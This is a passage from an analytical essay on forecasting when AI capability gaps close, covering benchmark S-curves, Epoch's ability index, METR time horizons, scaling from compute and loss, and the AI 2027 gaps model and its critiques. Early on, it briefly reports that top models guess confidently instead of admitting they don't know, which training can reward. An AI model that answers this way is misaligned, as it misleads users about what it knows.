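These weaknesses may have lasted because each has at least one of three features: an opponent looks for failures, no program can check the answer, or people have recorded few examples to learn from. In Go, an opponent looks for failures, and games with rings of stones are rare. Few people write down why a car won't fit into a space. Nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was the best one to try, and scientists publish few of their failed attempts. Most of what a new employee learns is never written down either.

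Some results on the Scale Labs site fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software tasks where automated tests can judge the code. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real remote-work projects, is 21.3%, by the newer Opus 5.5. The 78-point gap is large, but the projects differ from the software tasks in many other ways, so the lack of an automatic check can't explain all of it.

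Still, most difficult tasks have at least one of these three features, so the explanation fits them easily. Guessing is a better test because it has none of them. AA-Omniscience involves no opponent, its questions have known answers, and developers can write as many more as they like. By this explanation, the weakness should have been fixed early, yet one of the best models still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. Clock reading is a similar exception.

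The explanation also fails to account for some fast progress. OpenAI's best score on Humanity's Sixth Sense rose by 24 points in about two months, even though inferring what a picture implies is hard to check automatically and people seldom record how they do it.

A better test is whether training rewards the right behavior in the situations where a model fails. Facts are easy to check, but a model will still learn to guess if its training scores an honest "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. If so, guessing should fall quickly at any company willing to have its model answer fewer questions, and Google's low rates are at least consistent with that. Research judgment should improve more slowly, because the reward for choosing a good problem may come months later and depend on many other things. Learning on the job may need a new method, because ordinary training ends before the job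 begins.

Go doesn't fit even this revised explanation. The rules determine who wins every game, so KataGo received a clear reward for defending its rings. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of its practice games were against an attacker trying to exploit them, and new attackers still beat it. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might finally work. They found that defending against any one attack took little computing, but over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing as training against them.

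## Forecasting from measured trends

Forecasters can try to estimate when AI will reach human level at clock reading, puzzle games and software work by extending measured trends. They can't do this for the altered surgeon riddle or learning on the job, because nobody tracks scores for those over time. The trend they extend can be in scores on one benchmark, an index built from many benchmarks, the length of tasks that models complete, or the computing power and prediction error of training runs.

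### Fitting an S-curve to one benchmark

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line forever, because it stops at 100%. It usually rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve,

*s* = 1 / [1 + exp(−*a* − *bt*)],

where *s* is the score as a fraction, *t* is time, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the speed. Rearranging it gives

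ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = *a* + *bt*.

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is 0 at a score of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. On this scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, so two dated scores are enough to draw it.

On ClockBench, the best score rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later. In log-odds, that is a rise of 2.57, from −1.87 to +0.69. The human baseline of 90.7% is 2.28 in log-odds, 1.58 above the best score. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate, the best score would reach the human baseline in 1.58/2.57 of a year, or about seven months, in April 2027.

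That date depends on which scores the forecaster uses and how they are dated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model when ClockBench launched, had first come out in March 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, the current leader, came out in July 2026. GPT-5.4, which came between the two, scored 50.6%. The organizers also re-ran Gemini and got 18.9%.

| Scores used | How the scores are dated | Rise in log-odds per month | Models reach 90.7% |
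|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% and 66.7% | When the scores appeared | 0.21 | April 2027 |
| 13.3% and 66.7% | When the models came out | 0.17 | April 2027 |
| 18.9% (re-run) and 66.7% | When the models came out | 0.14 | June 2027 |
| 50.6% and 66.7% | When the models came out | 0.16 | May 2027 |
| 50.6% and 66.7% | When the scores appeared | 0.11 | November 2027 |

Switching to release dates starts the remaining wait two months earlier. In the first pair of rows, it also makes progress look slower, which cancels out the earlier start. In the last pair, it makes progress look faster, so the two effects together make the forecast date half a year earlier.

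Chance affects the forecast about as much. With only 180 clocks, Sol's score could be off by seven points either way, which would put the first forecast anywhere from February to July 2027. The human baseline came from a handful of people, and if the true figure were 95%, models would need about three months longer to match it.

A single test of GPT-6 Astra could move the forecast by most of a year. Astra has been out since September 2, but Sol's is still the latest top score. With the re-run Gemini score as the starting point, the trend line would reach the human baseline around the start of December 2026 if Astra scored 85% now, and in September 2027 if it did no better than Sol.

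All these forecasts also assume that the curve tops out at 100%. If 5% of the clocks had faulty answers, the ceiling would be 95%, and the seven months would become nearly ten. With a ceiling of 90%, models would never reach 90.7%. Two points aren't enough to estimate the ceiling, and even many early scores give little information about it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes, about a different measure, that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

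Scores near zero also cause problems. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity, so the calculation could not include that score.

### Testing the method on ARC-AGI-3

We can check how well this method would have worked on a gap that has since closed. In the plain harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.26% on March 25, 2026, 7.8% on July 9 and 30.2% on July 24. Astra then scored 62.7% on September 2. Here is what a forecaster would have predicted from each pair of earlier scores:

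| Scores used | Forecast for September 2 | Forecast date for the average tester's 48% |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 and July 9 | 34% | September 20 |
| March 25 and July 24 | 70% | August 11 |
| July 9 and July 24 | 97% | July 31 |

The score forecasts range from 34% to 97%, so they are nearly useless as a group. The date forecasts are much better. Astra passed 48% on September 2, and the worst forecast missed that date by about a month. When a curve is this steep, a small error in timing produces a large error in the score on any given day.

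A forecaster in the spring would have done much worse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, only 0.5 higher in log-odds than the March result. Even if that rise had taken just one month, at that rate 48% would have been more than ten months away, in early 2027. People most want forecasts before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard then.

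The three scores don't come from identical tests either. ARC Prize changed its scoring after March. According to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also had only a short time with that model, which scored 30.2%, and ran it at High effort but not at Max. Astra scored 54.8% at High, so at equal effort the second row's forecast of 70% was off by 15 points rather than seven.

From July 24 to September 2, the best score rose by 1.36 in log-odds. At its average speed over the past year, the best score on ClockBench would take more than six months to rise that much. Because benchmarks don't share a standard speed, we can't use one benchmark's speed to forecast another that has too few scores of its own.

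### Combining benchmarks into an ability index

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, and few models have taken all the same ones. An ability index combines them on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, assume that

score = σ[α(*C* − *D*)],

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as before, σ(*x*) = 1/[1 + exp(−*x*)]. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and small when they range from easy to very hard.

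The inputs were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Even if models A and C have no benchmark in common, they can be compared through a model B that has scores on a benchmark with each of them. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

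On this scale GPT-4o is at 1.77 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score about 33% and 88%.

The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The equation also gives a reason to expect straight lines in log-odds, because if ability rises by 0.55 a year, log-odds on a benchmark rise by 0.55α. Dates follow from the same equation. To match people who score *h*, a model needs an ability of

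*D* + ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)]/α.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3, and people score 90%. To match them, a model would need a capability score of 3.73, which is 1.08 above GPT-5, or about two years of progress. If the true difficulty were 2.5, it would take only about one year. This matters because Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly every model scores close to zero on those, so there is little evidence of how far models are from succeeding.

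The biggest simplification in these forecasts is treating ability as a single number. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A capability gap is a case like GeoBench, where a model does worse than its general ability predicts. A forecast of clock reading based on general ability would have been badly wrong for Claude Opus 4.6, a top-ranked model that could barely read a clock. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, which lean toward mathematics and reasoning and often don't resemble real work.

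Epoch now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two models released ten weeks apart should have differed by only two or three points. For comparison, GPT-4o scores 127 and OpenAI's o3 scores 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

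Ho and colleagues found that the trend sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of ability a year. If they had made a forecast in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, it would have been slightly too low. They also tested on simulated data whether their method could detect such a change early. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. We should therefore be slow to conclude from a couple of strong releases that progress has sped up.

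### METR's time horizon

An index value of 174 is hard to interpret by itself. METR, an independent evaluator, measures ability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

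METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task. For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*.

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The log-odds are zero at 50% success, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, that factor is about five, and a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about two hours at 80%.

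Neither figure means that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how fast the horizon has grown, using a larger set of 228 tasks. Its doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

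| Trend measured from | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

These differences in rate can change a forecast by about a year. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, a working month, takes log₂(160/12), or 3.7 doublings. That would take 11 months at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest.

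The starting point is even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the middle doubling time of 131 days, reaching 160 hours would take 21 months from the bottom of that range and less than six from the top. The range is wide because METR has few long tasks and models had nearly mastered the test. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the other times were estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

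The growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for such errors. Plausible errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double, but the ratios between them stay the same, and so does the doubling time. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the doubling time. They could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

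Making a task ten times longer also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement. Their curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's. Part of the growth in horizons since GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may therefore have taken less improvement than it seemed to.

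METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures from AI companies' own research. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from which tasks researchers choose to give to AI, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

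In November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

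Time horizons differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon from one field can be badly misleading in another. For example, the best model on ClockBench misreads a third of the clock faces, although a person reads a clock in seconds. Judging by software alone, a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks should almost never fail at a task that short.

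### Forecasting from computing power

All of these methods extend past results without accounting for what produced them. Another approach starts from the computing power used for training, which companies plan and pay for in advance. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of computing power.

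They collected results for about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. Many of these models were poorly tuned, so an average would understate what was possible. They instead drew a curve that 98% of the models should fall below:

attainable score = *y*₀ + *L*σ(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*).

Here *C* is the number of calculations used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The curve rises from a score of *y*₀ to a ceiling of *y*₀ + *L*. At 10²⁴ calculations, the attainable score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

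To get a date from this, a forecaster also has to predict spending. If a task needs 100 times as much computing power as today's models use, and computing power grows fourfold a year, the wait is log 100/log 4, or about 3.3 years. If it grows threefold a year, the wait is about 4.2 years.

Zhang and colleagues then tested their curves on models released in the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the curve kept moving up because developers were getting better results from the same computing power. The method therefore worked best where progress depended mainly on the size of the training run, and less well where better training methods mattered.

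That result is useful, but it is a limited test of forecasting. A cruder rule that ignored computing power and used one fixed score per benchmark had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The test also left out new models that used more computing power than the earlier ones, and forecasting the best future models requires extending the curve into that range.

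### Forecasting from training loss

Computing power is an input that companies can use well or badly. Training loss measures the result by how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability *q*, the loss for that fragment is −ln *q*. Training loss is the average of these values, and lower is better. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, expresses the same measure as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two such options.

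Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss as a common measure of progress. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

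This break could mean that the remaining gaps will close much sooner, or it may be a one-time catch-up. The first reading conflicts with standard scaling laws, which predict that each further tenfold increase in computing power will reduce loss by less than the one before. In support of the second, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that when it succeeded in early 2026, two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at almost the same time. If so, the seven-fold rate should not last. Results from a few more models would help to decide between these readings.

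The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on.

The bigger difficulty is predicting abilities from loss. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to reason and passed ARC-AGI-1 during that time. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but were 22 points apart on Epoch's index, a gap Lorica attributes largely to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes the general point for Anthropic that loss helps predict how strong a model will be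 after the first stage of training but doesn't include what reinforcement learning adds.

Even the recent break in loss has no matching break in the ability indexes. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, a difference that loss doesn't capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026; the Swedish title means "METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). Until someone establishes how the two measures are connected, a faster fall in loss is a reason to expect faster progress in general, but we can't use it to predict when models will be able to read clocks.

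### Why single gaps close in jumps

The ability index rose fairly steadily for years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than 60% within one summer. These trends are compatible because a steady improvement in a basic skill can produce a sudden improvement in a task that uses the skill many times.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last:

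| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |

The first column improves at a constant rate, but someone who saw only the second would conclude that models had suddenly learned the task. These numbers closely resemble the successive scores on ARC-AGI-3. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, since ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit and players can recover from mistakes, but this kind of compounding probably contributed to the scores.

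Other gaps depend on one missing skill. In *Pokémon Red*, for example, improvements in Claude's other skills would not have shown up in its progress through Victory Road while it overlooked the switches in the floor.

An average hides jumps of both kinds. Suppose developers close 120 gaps over ten years, each suddenly and independently of the others. About 12 would close in a typical year, and in two years out of three the number would be between 9 and 15. The total would look like a steady trend, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the gap in clock reading would close first or last.

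The same thing can happen with companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, separates Epoch's index by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025, when it may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning. On this reading, each company sped up once, but someone who saw only the best score at each date could mistake the second speed-up for a further acceleration of the whole field.

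A new training method can also help with some tasks much more than others. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work.

Forecasts go wrong at such moments even when they use much more than scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare how different models had solved easy questions, then predicted from those comparisons how the models would do on hard ones. Over two recent half-years, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that new models were no better than the last ones. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models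 of early 2025.

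## Forecasting one gap at a time, and how forecasters have done

Trend lines don't help with a weakness that nobody has scored over time, or with a goal that depends on closing several gaps. Forecasters can instead list what AI systems still lack, estimate how long each gap will take to close, and combine the estimates. For an AI that could replace a video editor, the list might include following a long story, learning a client's taste and noticing when a cut looks wrong. Each of these is easier to think about than the whole job, and people who disagree about the date can find out which item they disagree about.

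The best-known forecast of this kind is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

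### The list in AI 2027

Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks on which people get up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic guess when AI will score about as well there as the best human would. They then list what such a system would still lack. Each milestone on the list includes all the earlier ones, so the times between them can simply be added. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for the same list. The figures below are months of progress at the pace of 2024, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets:

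| What the system must still learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects, with tests and clear instructions | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only a vague description | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialized work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
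| The required speed and cost | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The third row shows where some of these numbers came from. Lifland started with an estimate of 1 to 18 months for AI to manage without RE-Bench's automatic scoring. He multiplied it by 2 to 10, because real work can be much harder to check than RE-Bench tasks, and kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because the earlier milestones would already have covered the rest. He then used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, which gave roughly 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic also used data from METR's tasks. On messier tasks of under an hour, the best model of February 2025 did about as well as a model from 15 months earlier had done on tidy ones. On longer tasks the lag was seven months.

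The sums in the last row are not the model's forecasts, partly because the estimates are lopsided. Jurkovic gives the speed-and-cost gap a median of 6 months and an 80% range of 1 to 36 months. The model assumes that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is then σ = (ln 6)/1.28, or about 1.4, and the average delay is 6 × exp(σ²/2), or about 16 months. The small chance of a very long delay raises the average far above the median.

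The model also assumes that research speeds up as AI starts helping with it. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. The computational physicist titotal, who went through the code, found that Lifland's median date would have been four years later without this speedup. The assumption therefore mattered more than any single gap on the list.

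In the April version, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. All three 80% ranges ended in 2044 or later.

### Why it matters whether gaps close together

Suppose five gaps remain and each has an 80% chance of closing within two years. If they close independently, the chance that all five close is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a single cause drives them, so that either all of them close or none do, the chance is 80%. The same five estimates can therefore make the whole job unlikely or likely, depending on how the gaps are related.

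Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, so a simulation with one long gap tends to have others. In the five-gap example, this gives a 59% chance that all five close in time.

Some correlation is likely, because all the gaps depend on the same supply of computing power and a single new method can close several of them, as reasoning training did for many problems in mathematics and code. But the correlation is not perfect, since Claude Opus 4.6 led a popular ranking of models while misreading nine clocks in ten. It could be negative for some pairs if work on one gap takes researchers away from another, and the chance of closing all five could then be below 33%.

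A list can also be incomplete. Suppose there is an even chance that the job needs something nobody has listed, and that this missing item would itself have an even chance of arriving in time. Each figure then falls by a quarter:

| How the five gaps are related | List is complete | List may lack an item |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 25% |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 59% | 44% |
| All close or none does | 80% | 60% |

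In *Comments on AI 2027*, an online discussion, a critic argued that this happens routinely because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. A respondent answered that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Patel, who once expected reasoning to be the last big step to AGI, is an example of the critic's point.

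Lifland and Jurkovic did include a row for missing items. It makes up about an eighth of Lifland's total and a fifth of FutureSearch's. Nobody can derive this number from data, but leaving out the row would set it to zero. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model. All the forecasters gave later dates once they allowed for things outside the model: 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

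### What titotal found in the model

titotal objected less to particular numbers than to the model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance in 2026. But the simulation never used that curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

A more serious problem concerned the largest gap, the one for month-long projects. Each forecaster gave a probability of 40% or 45% that METR's time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even an endless series of doublings takes only

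4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for superhuman coders. The forecast barely depends on how good AI is today, so it can't be based much on evidence about current systems.

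titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that point. There were only 11 data points, and the full model had more than a dozen adjustable settings.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes, paid titotal $500 and agreed that they should perhaps drop RE-Bench. They defended using judgment where data is missing, and said the model was still the least bad one available. I think both sides were right about what they cared about most. The model is a clear way to write down opinions. It shows, for example, that FutureSearch and Jurkovic disagreed most about work without tests. But the simulation adds almost no evidence to the opinions that went into it.

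### How the forecast moved

The later revisions show how unstable such a forecast can be:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland, gaps model) | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland, revised gaps model) | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's settings, new model) | December 2031 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
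| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all authors) | 2027 |

The last milestone is harder than full automation of coding, so the forecast has moved earlier by more than the difference between the dates.

The largest correction in May 2025 was for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in AI takes more research than the last. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the list of gaps with a simulation that starts from METR's time horizon and models how computing power, researchers and help from AI itself would change the time horizon's growth. Its forecast for superhuman coders was up to five years later than that of the group's old time-horizon model. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before coding was fully automated, partly because a bug in the old code had exaggerated this help.

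That assumption failed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo had previously forecast full automation of coding for late 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates but added two new ways of estimating them, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By then they thought it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation.

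Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own help accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers working without it.

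The AI 2027 scenario has done better than these swings suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to 75%. By the August update it was 70% to 90%. On the narrower measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, reality was five months ahead of the scenario, according to the November post.

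Correcting an error in the model moved its forecast further from the date its authors now expect. The original model may have been closer because two mistakes partly cancelled out, but we won't know until the milestone arrives or fails to arrive.

### How other forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

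In August 2025, Todd joined a panel run by forecasting researchers and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track. Most forecasters expected three hours, which models reached in April.

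He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds these steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is 0.20. A forecaster who counted percentage points would have expected far too little progress on a benchmark with low early scores.

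Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the panel Todd joined, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is a 4% chance for the first year, which is when it happened. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such progress in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

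Todd's title overstates a little, because one group came close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how 421 people did on questions about the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
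| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exactly right. The one clear overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to that benchmark's faulty tests. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the others, so an accurate one-year benchmark forecast is little evidence that someone's long-range forecast is right.

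Older surveys asked about one task at a time. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The median answers included 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and about 2022 for folding laundry. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, years before the median forecast. But in November 2026 Ege Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

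Such surveys also depend heavily on wording. As the AI Futures Project notes, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. That 69-year gap is hard to explain by companies taking time to adopt technology or people preferring human workers, though both make some delay reasonable. It seems more likely that people imagine different obstacles when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks. A forecast made from a list of obstacles may likewise depend on which ones the forecaster thinks of.

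Forecasters erred in the other direction on Pokémon. People on the forecasting site Metaculus expected Claude to finish the game sooner than it did, according to one participant, who blamed the error partly on his own encouraging progress reports. They did much better in 2026, when from February they mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June, and it finished in May. They had already watched a model reach the last cave and get stuck there, so they had only one obstacle left to estimate.

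### Three bets

A bet requires both sides to write down in advance what counts as closing a gap, though the terms can favor one side more than they seem to.

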